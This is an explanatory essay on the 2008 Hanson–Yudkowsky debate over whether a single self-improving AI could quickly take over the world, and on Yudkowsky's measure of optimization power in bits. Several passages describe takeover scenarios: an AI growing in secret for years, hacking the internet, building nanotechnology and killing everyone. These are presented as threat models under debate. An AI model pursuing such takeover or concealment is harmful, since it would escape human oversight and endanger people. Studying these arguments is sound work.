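# Optimization power in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on local AI takeoff

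## The 2008 exchange and what was at issue

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about takeoff, the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could well go through takeoff quickly and alone, and become powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. They called a fast takeoff "foom".

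Both men argued mostly from examples of growth, or failure to grow, outside AI: living species, human brains, farming, industry, a 1960s research team, and computer chip manufacturing. Yudkowsky described what these cases had in common as optimization. An optimization process is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one, because very few arrangements of molecules make a working wing, yet it has produced wings many times. A human engineer is another, for the same reason. Yudkowsky measured a process's optimization power, in bits, by how improbable its results would be if picked at random.

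A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices, including its choices between gambles, maximize the expected value of those numbers. Yudkowsky's two main examples of optimization were evolution and humans, but he wrote in his first long post of the debate that "neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions", and that viewing either as an optimization process was an approximation meant to capture the kind of work they do. Readers who know later arguments about AI risk may still assume that the AI discussed in 2008 had a utility function.

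### How the exchange ran

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of their comments. When it was published, Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book.

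They had argued about AI long before that. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied on a mailing list to Hanson's argument that progress in AI probably depended on many small insights that take years to pick up. Hanson had reasoned that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress, someone could put them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Nothing like that was true. Yudkowsky answered with a report on the biologist Orr, who disputed the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations. Ten years later they still disagreed about big and small insights, and Yudkowsky still drew on evolution.

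The first round of 2008 was short. In June Hanson posted on long-run growth and what it suggests about machine intelligence. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which he called a down payment on his views, and Hanson answered the same day. Both were about to travel. Yudkowsky complained that the argument had come too early, before he had written the posts explaining what an optimization process was. He wrote some of them over the following months, including *Optimization* (2008), which appeared on 13 September.

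The main round began on 12 November, when Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. It ended on 15 December. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts and the economist James Miller one, all on emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. The 2008 part of the book has fifty-five chapters, twenty-seven by Hanson, twenty-five by Yudkowsky and three by the guests. The June posts are the eleventh and twelfth chapters, after ten from November, so readers of the book meet Yudkowsky's definition of optimization later than readers of the blog did. The editors also changed some wording, replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion". The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the original titles.

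### The disputed claim

In *Setting The Stage*, his summary of their positions on 18 November 2008, Hanson thought his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI (one that programmers write directly, without copying a brain) would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

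The guess was low. In the comments, Yudkowsky put his odds at over 70% for the next century, and Hanson conceded that the disagreement was substantial. Hanson also explained that his own odds were for a sudden takeoff given that somebody builds a hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky's figure allowed for the chance that nobody builds one within the century, so his conditional odds were presumably even higher.

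Around this one claim there was a good deal of common ground. Hanson listed seven points on which he took the two of them to agree:

- Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and people should be thinking about it already.
- Hand-coding and brain emulation are both feasible routes to it, and hand-coding would take a few big insights and many little ones.
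- It will probably arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
- Many people say silly things on the subject, and the right response is to ignore them, since believing the opposite is no better.
- Mathematics and deep insights, above all from probability theory, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy.
- Long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, though not strongly so.
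- Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed only modestly about whether emulation or hand-coded AI would arrive first. Hanson expected emulation first, because reasonable projections put it two to six decades away and most veteran AI researchers thought hand-coded AI was many decades off. Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI first.

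Hanson traced their large disagreement to a difference of method. He used concepts from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested on many cases over decades. He wrote that Yudkowsky used his own concepts, which few others had yet adopted, and that it was therefore up to Yudkowsky to show how they led to his conclusion. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fit past growth curves. Yudkowsky said the idea had never occurred to him. He thought his view of optimization could support only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that progress should speed up if the engineers think a million times faster.

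He defended this with an example about Socrates. One person predicts that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died. Another, who has never seen a poisoning, predicts it from knowing what coniine, the poison in hemlock, does at the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky wanted predictions of the second sort because he thought no earlier event would resemble a self-improving AI closely enough to base a forecast on. Hanson rejected this framing, replying that every comparison leaves out some details and keeps others, and that the only test is whether it keeps the ones that matter for the purpose. This dispute over method helps explain how they could agree on the facts of a historical case and still draw opposite lessons from it.

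### Two short statements of the argument

When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea of a self-improving machine, Yudkowsky said it wasn't his and pointed to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Good's account, a smart mind makes itself smarter, and the smarter mind is better at doing it again. Recursion here means this kind of feedback, in which an optimizer's output improves the optimizer itself. Hanson replied that earlier accounts had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what growth economists usually work out, and he asked for the best version so that he could criticize it.

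When none came, he wrote one himself, in the post "AI Go Foom". (The book dates it 10 November, which must be a mistake, since Hanson opens by quoting his own post of 18 November.) He summarized Yudkowsky's argument as follows. A machine intelligence can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people understand their brains too poorly to change them much except by thinking new thoughts. A mind that concentrates on improving itself can probably keep improving indefinitely if it meets no fixed limit. Its growth may be slow while it is dumb, but it speeds up as the mind gets smarter, and speeds up more if the mind can usefully change more of its own parts. So, other things equal, a machine intelligence grows faster than a human brain. The faster-growing system eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its growth-rate advantage is large enough, a single computer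 could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky gave the "format" of his own thesis rather than accepting this version or correcting it line by line. He apologized twice for being rushed. He proposed breaking down the history of optimization on Earth into the resources that went into the search, the efficiency with which the process used them, and the neighbourhood of possibilities it could reach. The next step was to fit any reasonable set of curves to that history and apply the same curves to an AI that puts a large part of its new ideas straight back into its own efficiency, as no earlier process had done. The result, he wrote, is either flat or a foom, depending on whether the AI starts below or above a certain threshold.

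He illustrated the feedback with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed *c*, the distance covered is *x* = *ct*, a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already gone, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and *x* grows exponentially. Exponential growth alone falls short of a foom, since a savings account with a fixed interest rate also grows exponentially. Hanson's summary makes a stronger assumption, at least if "growth rate" has its usual meaning of percentage growth, because the rate itself rises with intelligence. If it rises in direct proportion to intelligence *x*, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and the solution, *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), becomes infinite at the finite time *t* = 1/(*kx*₀). No real system does that, but the equations show how much depends on the strength of the loop. Hanson raised this objection in December. He argued that if you choose two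 things that speed each other up and ignore everything else, including diminishing returns, the mathematics can suggest growth to infinity, whereas a real foom needs a loop much stronger than all the effects that work against it.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky mentions a utility function. Hanson describes "a mind" that "focuses on improving itself", which sounds like an actor with a purpose, but programmers could just as well have given it that focus. Yudkowsky describes an AI that turns its output back on itself, which would fit any system set up to do so. Both versions need some standard for judging one design better than another, but a ranking is enough. The conclusion is about what the machine could do, and neither writer adds a premise about what it would want.

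Both statements also fail to account for the AI's competitors. Hanson compares the growth of one machine with the growth of one human brain, then concludes that the machine could beat the world. But the world contains billions of brains, the tools they have built and, by that time, probably other AI projects with similar machines. Yudkowsky's curve likewise describes only one AI. Even if both statements are right, a further argument has to show why one project would get so far ahead of all the others.

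In his first reply to the comment, Hanson noted that the thesis seemed to depend crucially on a distinction between ordinary innovations and "meta" innovations, which improve the optimizer itself, with only the meta ones raising the growth rate. He added that growth economists also distinguish changes that raise growth rates from those that do not, and said he would watch how the two distinctions compared.

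### Speed, locality and the kind of agent

"A single AI suddenly takes over the world" runs together three questions which the debate itself gives reason to separate.

Hanson, reviewing the argument on 10 December, took Yudkowsky to be claiming that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. That did not sound right to Yudkowsky, unless Hanson meant the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he thought it would be a coincidence for the process to fall in the narrow window that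 people find neither instant nor slow. Hanson did not object to the speed itself, since his own extrapolation from earlier growth modes had the world economy doubling every week to month after its next transition. He found it incredible that such growth would happen inside one small project.

The question of locality is whether one project would gain a decisive lead or many would advance together. Hanson's post "Friendliness Factors" is entirely about this question. He asked what makes the best of several competing firms much better than the rest, using lawnmowers and cell phones as examples. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins bring in resources for later ones. It shrinks when information leaks and when firms need one another's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and said that a better title would have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He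 added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, and focused mostly on this and cumulative advantage. Both men could therefore state the case for and against a local takeoff in terms that also apply to ordinary firms.

Speed and locality affect each other. Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that "we're still talking about a local foom", and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done. Hanson thought a single dominant mind was much more likely to exist eventually than to arise suddenly and without warning. A takeoff can therefore be slow and local, or fast and shared. When the two debated in person in June 2011, the motion combined speed and locality. It stated that the first movers in an intelligence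 explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than those of the farming and industrial revolutions did (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Hanson opposed the motion, and he later criticized the same kind of scenario in his book *Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he describes it as a small team with one AI system, tiny resources and a single big innovation in software architecture.

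The remaining question is what kind of agent, if any, the winner would be. Hanson and Yudkowsky at first used "unfriendly" in different senses. Hanson applied it to an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used it for an AI's final values and behaviour, and that a mind far stronger than any other could be entirely friendly if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. The winner's goals determine how it uses its lead, not how large the lead is. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in June, when he wrote that an AI that improves its own source code would not be tied to the growth rates of the human economy. He added that it would not have to cooperate with large societies of equals whose goal systems differ from its own, "but that's a separate topic".

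## How optimization power was measured, and how it differs from a utility function

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power starts from a ranking. Someone lists every outcome that could have come about, orders the list from worst to best by the preferences of the process under study, and counts how many outcomes rank at least as high as the one the process reached. Dividing this count by the number of all outcomes gives the probability that a random pick would have done as well or better. In the September post Yudkowsky took the reciprocal of this probability and then its logarithm to base 2. If *N* is the number of all outcomes and *m* the number at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power in bits is

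log₂(*N*/*m*), which is the same as −log₂(*m*/*N*).

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 possible designs for a pump and chooses the fifth best. Five designs are at least that good, including the chosen one, so a random pick would do as well or better with a probability of 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. The base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is about 11, so the choice shows about 11 bits of optimization power. Choosing the best design would have shown 13.3 bits, and choosing one from the middle of the ranking would have shown 1 bit. Each further bit halves the share of designs that are good enough, so 20 bits correspond to about one in a million. When outcomes form a continuum and can't be counted, a "measure" replaces the count by assigning a size to each region of the space. *m* is then the size of the region containing outcomes at least as good as the chosen one, and *N* is the size of the whole space.

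The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the October post that restated the definition, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that most optimization processes produce results far rarer than one in a trillion. Getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take many more than a trillion attempts.

A score in bits measures an outcome, so a lucky pick can score high too. A random pick from a long list scores about 1.4 bits on average, and one random pick in 2,000 does as well as the engineer. To tell skill from luck, an observer needs repeated results or a result too unlikely to be luck.

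Yudkowsky's standard example was a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that are vehicles work less well. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is optimized, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car. Popular audiences told Yudkowsky that this sounded like creationism. He answered that creationists are right that random shuffling would never assemble a rabbit, but that they overlook natural selection, through which useful chance mutations accumulate over billions of years. Such designs are improbable relative to a random pick. He had written in June, in *Optimization and the Singularity*, that "improbably" good designs become probable when an optimization process is at work.

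### A ranking of outcomes and a scale of utilities

The number of bits depends only on the order of the outcomes. If the 10,000 pumps are scored from 1 for the worst to 10,000 for the best, the engineer's pump scores 9,996. Squaring every score, or raising only the best pump's score to a million, leaves the same five pumps at or above the engineer's choice, so the result is still 11 bits.

A choice between gambles does depend on the scores. Suppose the engineer can take the fifth-best pump for certain, or toss a coin between the best pump and a middling one that scores 5,001. On the first set of scores, the toss averages about 7,500, and the certain pump is the better choice. If the best pump scores a million, the toss averages about 502,500, and an agent that maximizes expected value takes it. Making this choice requires information that is in a utility function but not in a ranking or in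 the bits. Averaging the bits gives about 7 for the toss and 11 for the certain pump, but that would treat a design's rarity as its value.

An example in *Measuring Optimization Power* shows that an outcome can be much better than the alternative without being rare. A single switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position takes only one bit of optimization, because one of its two positions is right, but the difference in utility is enormous. Yudkowsky also used the switch to connect his measure with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Removing one bit of uncertainty from the switch adds at least one bit somewhere else, for example to a photon of waste heat, so total entropy does not fall. The result still ranks higher in the preference ordering, since nobody cares about the photon's state.

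Yudkowsky preferred a ranking partly because utilities have no fixed unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying every utility by 5, doesn't change which options a system would choose. The average utility a system can achieve, which he considered as a definition of intelligence in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post from the end of October 2008, therefore can't be used to compare two minds that want different things. Rarity can be. If one engineer wants a cheap pump and another wants a quiet one, each can score 11 bits on their own ranking. He also wanted to recognize intelligence by observing it, so he could not start by assuming that a system had a fixed utility function, "or even any utility function at all".

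Yudkowsky used a utility function to score plans whose results were uncertain. An observer who knows the planner's utility function, and has probabilities for what each plan would lead to, can find the fraction of possible plans with expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's and convert it into bits as before. Yudkowsky warned that if the planner knows more than the observer, some of its plans will look worse to the observer than they are, and the observer will underestimate its power. The main sign of this would be that the planner keeps doing better on average than the observer expected. A real planner nearly always faces uncertainty, so a full account of how well it plans will usually need a utility function, though one isn't needed to measure how rare its results are.

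### Inconsistent preferences

In *Optimization and the Singularity*, Yudkowsky defines optimization processes by describing how natural selection and human intelligence hit very small targets "defined by implicit preferences". Natural selection's preference is for more efficient replicators, while human preferences are more complicated. He immediately adds that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so the term "optimization process" describes them only approximately.

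The approximation works better with some kinds of inconsistency than others. A person may rank all outcomes in a stable order but choose inconsistently between gambles, taking a risk when it is described as a chance to win and refusing the same risk when it is described as a chance to lose. No utility function fits these choices, but optimization power can still be measured in bits because that calculation uses the ranking of outcomes, which remains stable.

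A circular ranking is a bigger problem for the measure. In evolutionary biology, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Following these comparisons around the circle ranks each variant at least as high as the others, so *m* equals *N* and every result scores zero bits. Yudkowsky accepted that an observer can't interpret such a system as optimizing while it "churns through its cycles", unless the states it passes through are valuable in themselves.

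Lara Foster, a commenter on the September post, thought that people often have circular preferences like this. Her example was a man who lives on the street and longs for security, takes a tiring job to get it, and then finds security dull compared with the life he left. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, replied that the man makes these judgments at different times and in different circumstances, so his preferences need not be circular. A third imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours, in which case a sensible prisoner would not choose the same thing each time.

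These replies describe the outcomes in more detail, so that food for a hungry prisoner and food for a full one become two outcomes with different places in the ranking. But with enough detail, any behaviour fits some consistent ranking.

### Where the ranking comes from

Hanson raised this problem in the first comment under the September post. Without some restriction on which preferences are plausible, he wrote, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences", though he added that this did not seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that talk of preferences is justified when it helps an observer predict what will happen, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. Most things that people usefully describe as optimizers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed several times, and optimizers of the same kind, such as humans,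 often have similar preferences.

He stated the test in terms of message length. Suppose a coin lands in some irregular sequence over 30 tosses. The chance of exactly that sequence is about one in a billion, or 30 bits. Claiming that a hidden mind wanted the sequence doesn't shorten the description, because stating what the mind wanted means writing out the same 30 bits. By contrast, "it is trying to win" is a short message that rules out a great many final positions in a game against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An opponent could predict that Deep Blue would win without being able to predict its moves, whereas nobody can predict where billiard balls will come to rest without working out the collisions on the way.

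*Measuring Optimization Power* also requires that no better description be available that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, an observer can report that fact without saying the coin wants to land heads. Yudkowsky called this a condition on the observer's knowledge more than on the thing observed. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans from the workings of their brains without needing the idea that they want anything.

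A commenter under the October post objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a highly optimized result is strong evidence for an optimizer. The measure uses the probability of a result *at least* this good, which the commenter thought repeated a familiar mistake with p-values. A 10-bit result arises by chance only once in 1,024 tries. But if every optimizer that might be present would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was there. The objection is sound as a point about inference, but it doesn't affect the definition. Bits measure how rare a result is, and to infer an optimizer from that, an observer also needs to know what a likely optimizer would have done.

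The measure therefore still depends on goals, because a number of bits has no meaning without a ranking. Reversing the ranking of pumps reduces the engineer's choice from 11 bits to less than a thousandth of a bit, although the pump and the way the engineer found it are unchanged. Still, an observer can infer the ranking, and nothing in the system has to represent it. The final goal can even remain unknown. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery whose cables were flexible high-temperature superconductors. An engineer could see that these were an extremely good solution to the problem of moving electricity without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

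Yudkowsky's phrase for the sort of AI he was concerned about, "Really Powerful Optimization Process", goes back to 2004, the year of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal for what a friendly AI should aim at. There he described an AI, trained to make people smile, that might acquire a utility function and satisfy it by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also listed a self-modifying system that keeps no fixed optimization target, such as directed evolution, among the ways to wipe out the human species. So he already thought that a process could be dangerous without a stable utility function. In September 2008, before the debate, he wrote that a powerful optimization process was the "necessary and sufficient" concept for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. It makes no difference whether anyone would call a machine really intelligent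 if it hacks into the internet, builds nanotechnology and kills everyone.

### Dividing by the resources used

Optimization power doesn't account for the resources used in a search. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, observed that the "best" method by this standard is usually exhaustive search. An engineer who tests all 10,000 pumps is certain to get the full 13.3 bits. Yudkowsky wanted a measure of intelligence that would put human engineers above natural selection, which has had billions of years and an entire planet to work with. In his September post, he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once proposed to him that an AI's memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth might indicate how intelligent it was. Yudkowsky thought this wrongly counted resources in the AI's favor, since memory and processing power are things a system uses to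 get its results.

The October definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" refers to dividing optimization power by the resources used. "Cross-domain" excludes systems that do only one thing well. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other does. Humans build both, along with a vast range of other things.

The second half of the definition also answered Hanson's question about how optimization power differed from wealth and other kinds of power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter complained that by this standard a man becomes less intelligent when he loses his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

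In a comment that Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Hanson wrote, "Simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense". He recommended instead a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. One can then ask how much output rises when a single input increases and the rest stay fixed.

Random search shows why the simple ratio is a poor measure of intelligence. Testing a thousand designs at random from a very large space and keeping the best yields about 10 bits on average, or a hundredth of a bit per test. Testing a million yields about 20 bits, or a fifty-thousandth of a bit per test. The method is the same in both cases, but its intelligence as measured by the ratio is five hundred times lower in the longer search.

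Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He compared a mind that reaches 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and one that reaches 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to steps, but he thought the second was probably the better design. An 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, and the second mind hit it with only twice the computation. He called dividing by total resources "handwaving", a way to remind people to consider the resources used. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, but many pairs of minds can't be ranked.

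He doubted that production functions would do better, however. Two copies of the same computer file are worth about as much as one, so information does not add up as tonnes of grain do. Economists get around this with market prices, but somebody has to set those prices, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". Prices set inside an economy therefore can't be used to measure how intelligent that economy is. Similarly, if a single mind would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory, memory may really be worth more to it, or it may be bad at using its processor. An observer can't tell which from its choices alone. He posed this to Hanson and other economists as an open question.

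Even after the concession, Muehlhauser (2012) adopted the ratio "optimization power divided by resources used" as a definition of intelligence, arguing that of two agents with equal power, the one that needs less time and computation seems to be optimizing more intelligently. That argument supports comparing two agents that achieve the same result, but it does not show that twice the ratio means twice the intelligence.

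### Objections to the count

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked whether Yudkowsky had considered how to choose a measure over the possible solutions, since real solutions do not come in a list that can be counted. The choice greatly affects the score. Adding 90,000 useless designs to the 10,000 pumps raises the engineer's score from 11 bits to more than 14, though the engineer has done nothing new. Similarly, the Corolla scores far higher when compared with all arrangements of its atoms than when compared only with working vehicles.

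The fifth-best pump stays 3.3 bits ahead of the fiftieth-best when useless designs are added to the bottom of the list, because both scores rise by the same amount. But giving different weights to the good designs changes the gap. Two people who want to compare scores must first agree on the space and the weights, because neither the natural world nor the definition determines them.

The AI researcher Shane Legg, who had collected 71 definitions of intelligence, objected that a target's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to hit. A search can easily find a tiny target in a huge space if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, but may be practically unable to find a bigger target in a smaller space if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg answered that anyone who can do this, for instance by listing all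 the points in order of desirability, has already solved the problem.

The clearest example came from a commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby. One program has to output 10 million bits that are all the same as their neighbours, and another has to output 10 million bits that play as a nice-sounding song. Only two strings meet the first condition, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings sound like songs, so success at the second task counts as fewer bits. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

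Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see at once that a short program will do it, and don't notice the work of finding that program. A mind that could only try strings at random, with a tester that answered yes or no, would find the first task harder. He thought that difficulty depends on the searcher. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, whereas a human can study the curve and jump ahead, and neither method gives the slope's "inherent" difficulty. He took random selection as the base case and proposed to deal with difficulty one level up, by asking how hard it is to find a good method for searching the space. What impresses people would then be a more complicated quantity, which he wanted to build from optimization power.

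He made the same point with checkers when he replied to a similar objection under *Measuring Optimization Power*, citing a recent program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. If a problem stops counting once there is a mechanical way to solve it, then checkers "requires no optimization power", since the program gets through a game as predictably as water runs downhill. He offered this as the absurd result of the objection, but at least one reader took it as his own view and protested that a known solution does not remove the need for optimization. By his actual definition, the program does as well as anyone can from that position, so no player could earn more bits there. This answers the objection, but it also means that bits do not measure difficulty, and how difficult each improvement is for the AI that has to find it matters a great deal to an argument about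 takeoff.

Other commenters asked where an optimization process begins and ends. The same person would build a far better car today than in 1900 because of what others have discovered since. One commenter imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, running the same software, of which only one has enough energy nearby to get out. Their effects on the future would be completely different, so it is unclear whether the energy belongs to the process. Yudkowsky said that he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers" partly for this reason. He gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which takes not just one crew of people to produce but "an economy and a history of science", with much extra effort concentrated at the end.

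This answer is relevant to whether a takeoff would be local. The definition of optimization power applies to an economy as well as to an AI, and it does not favour a single machine over a world of people and firms trading with one another.

Readers kept trying to improve the measure. One later commenter distinguished power, which an observer can judge from results alone, from effort, which depends on the search method and the resources each step uses. Posts that link to *Measuring Optimization Power* include *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023) and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024).

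### Bits in the takeoff argument

Yudkowsky intended optimization power as a standard for thinking about practical methods that approximate it, and never claimed that anyone could calculate it for real problems. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he compared it to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which people can also approximate but not carry out in full.

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) gave no unit for the growth rate of a machine's "intelligence", a word he put in quotation marks, and Yudkowsky put no figures on the curves he proposed in reply. In his June post, Yudkowsky had asked readers to plot "optimization power in" against "optimized product out", and then imagine folding the graph in on itself. He called these analogies "at best good for qualitative predictions". The numbers he did give were for times. He could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven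 years if drugs that each added five IQ points came into use one after another, but he thought a self-improving AI with nanotechnology would not be limited to doubling times of a month. He said he reached both judgments by "eyeballing his mental graph".

Bits could not have replaced the mental graph without further assumptions. Suppose a process finds a one-in-a-thousand design in its first year, a one-in-a-million design in its second and a one-in-a-billion design in its third. This growth is exponential when measured by rarity but linear when measured in bits, at about 10, 20 and 30. The wheelbarrow equation yields exponential growth in whatever *x* stands for, so its prediction depends on the unit chosen. The feedback argument depends on how much one year's design helps with the next year's search, which neither unit measures.

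In a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky agreed with Sandberg's 2010 remark that there had been very little attempt to deal formally with Good's intelligence explosion thesis. He identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

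## Natural selection, farming and industry as tests of the optimization account

Nobody had built a self-improving AI in 2008, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had to look to the past for evidence of how far improvements lead to further improvements. They agreed about most of the events, but Yudkowsky wanted to measure how well each process searched for better designs, while Hanson wanted to measure how fast populations and economies grew.

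### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's post of 19 November, "The First World Takeover", begins before life existed. The chance of seeing a thing then, he wrote, depended only on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Stars are common because they form easily and burn for a long time. But a star that burns longer than its neighbours doesn't make the next star burn longer, so each new star is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Very little in such a universe is highly optimized, and an observer would have to look through about a trillion samples to find something with 40 bits of optimization.

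The first replicator, a molecule or group of molecules that made copies of itself, changed this. It may have been a short strand of RNA that formed by luck, or a ring of chemicals in which each made the next more likely to form. Yudkowsky supposed, for illustration, that it had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming and then made 10¹⁰ copies. Someone examining things at random would then have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of finding the pattern, 10¹⁰ times the earlier chance.

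He thought this increase mattered far less than the errors in some of the copies. Each faulty copy was a slightly different design, and the few that copied themselves better than the original became common and produced faulty copies of their own. The search became cumulative, with each success changing which designs came up next. In earlier chains of events, stars made planets more likely and planets made tidal pools more likely, but nothing selected for better stars or better planets.

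Yudkowsky treated the amount of living matter as irrelevant to life's progress. A single mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the copies of the first replicator. He imagined letting the primitive replicators grow to a few tons, then replacing them all with a few dozen cells from the distant future. Life would jump forward by billions of years, though anyone measuring it by weight would see a catastrophe because nearly all its mass would be gone. He expected the mass to return in "a handful of easy doublings". Bacteria would need more than fifty doublings, but they can double within hours.

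Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important here, though he thought life had probably started before the Earth did. He and Yudkowsky also agreed that the origin of life was an extremely local takeoff, since everything alive today descends from one small handful of atoms. Yudkowsky thought a very poor search won because nothing else was searching and there was nobody outside to trade improvements with. Hanson, in a post three days later, attributed life's lead over non-life to the enormous difficulty of leaking innovations between them. An AI project, however, would start in a world full of skilled optimizers who can read, copy and hire one another. On either explanation, the first replicator is a precedent for AI only if something cuts the project off from those optimizers or makes their search count for very little.

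Treating natural selection as optimization requires only a ranking of designs by how well they replicate, not a utility function. Yudkowsky specified that evolution had taken over the world, not the original replicating pattern, of which few copies remain.

### The protected meta level

In his June post, Yudkowsky distinguished what a process produces (the object level) from the part that does the optimizing (the meta level). Before humans, the object level consisted of cats, butterflies and dinosaurs, and the meta level was the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. A cat is far more complicated than this cycle. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, because natural selection started by accident in a tidal pool, whereas cats are the product of billions of years of selection.

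At the object level, one adaptation makes others possible, just as one scientific discovery leads to more. But genes do not normally change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky compared natural selection to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs without being changed by them.

Yudkowsky's main exception was sex, which added a step to the cycle itself by letting genes from two parents recombine before selection acted on them. Cells and DNA were other exceptions. He thought these changes were so powerful and rare that biologists divide the history of life by them. But they were modest as engineering, since any good programmer, he wrote, has ideas like these in the first ten minutes of thinking about how to design a system.

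The human brain is also a protected level. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, so the work of cat brains never accumulates. Humans pass on their skills through language and writing, and their inventions do accumulate, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and science change the brain only shallowly. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not become a perfect Bayesian reasoner by doing so, and no training can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein.

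Yudkowsky's folded graph of optimization power in and product out starts from this distinction. While the meta level stays fixed, the power going in is roughly constant, so a graph of products over time shows most of what is happening. The products may still accelerate, because good designs tend to lie near better ones. Yudkowsky pictured a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands have better neighbours, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". The products of an AI that redesigns itself include its own power to search, so the output of the graph becomes the input. Progress over time would then look completely different, even if the relation between power and product were the same as it has always been on Earth. The machine code would remain fixed at first, and later only the laws of physics would, but neither of these does any optimizing.

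Yudkowsky expected an AI below his threshold to make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He answered the objection that a stronger AI would meet diminishing returns by arguing that the evolution of human brains didn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step.

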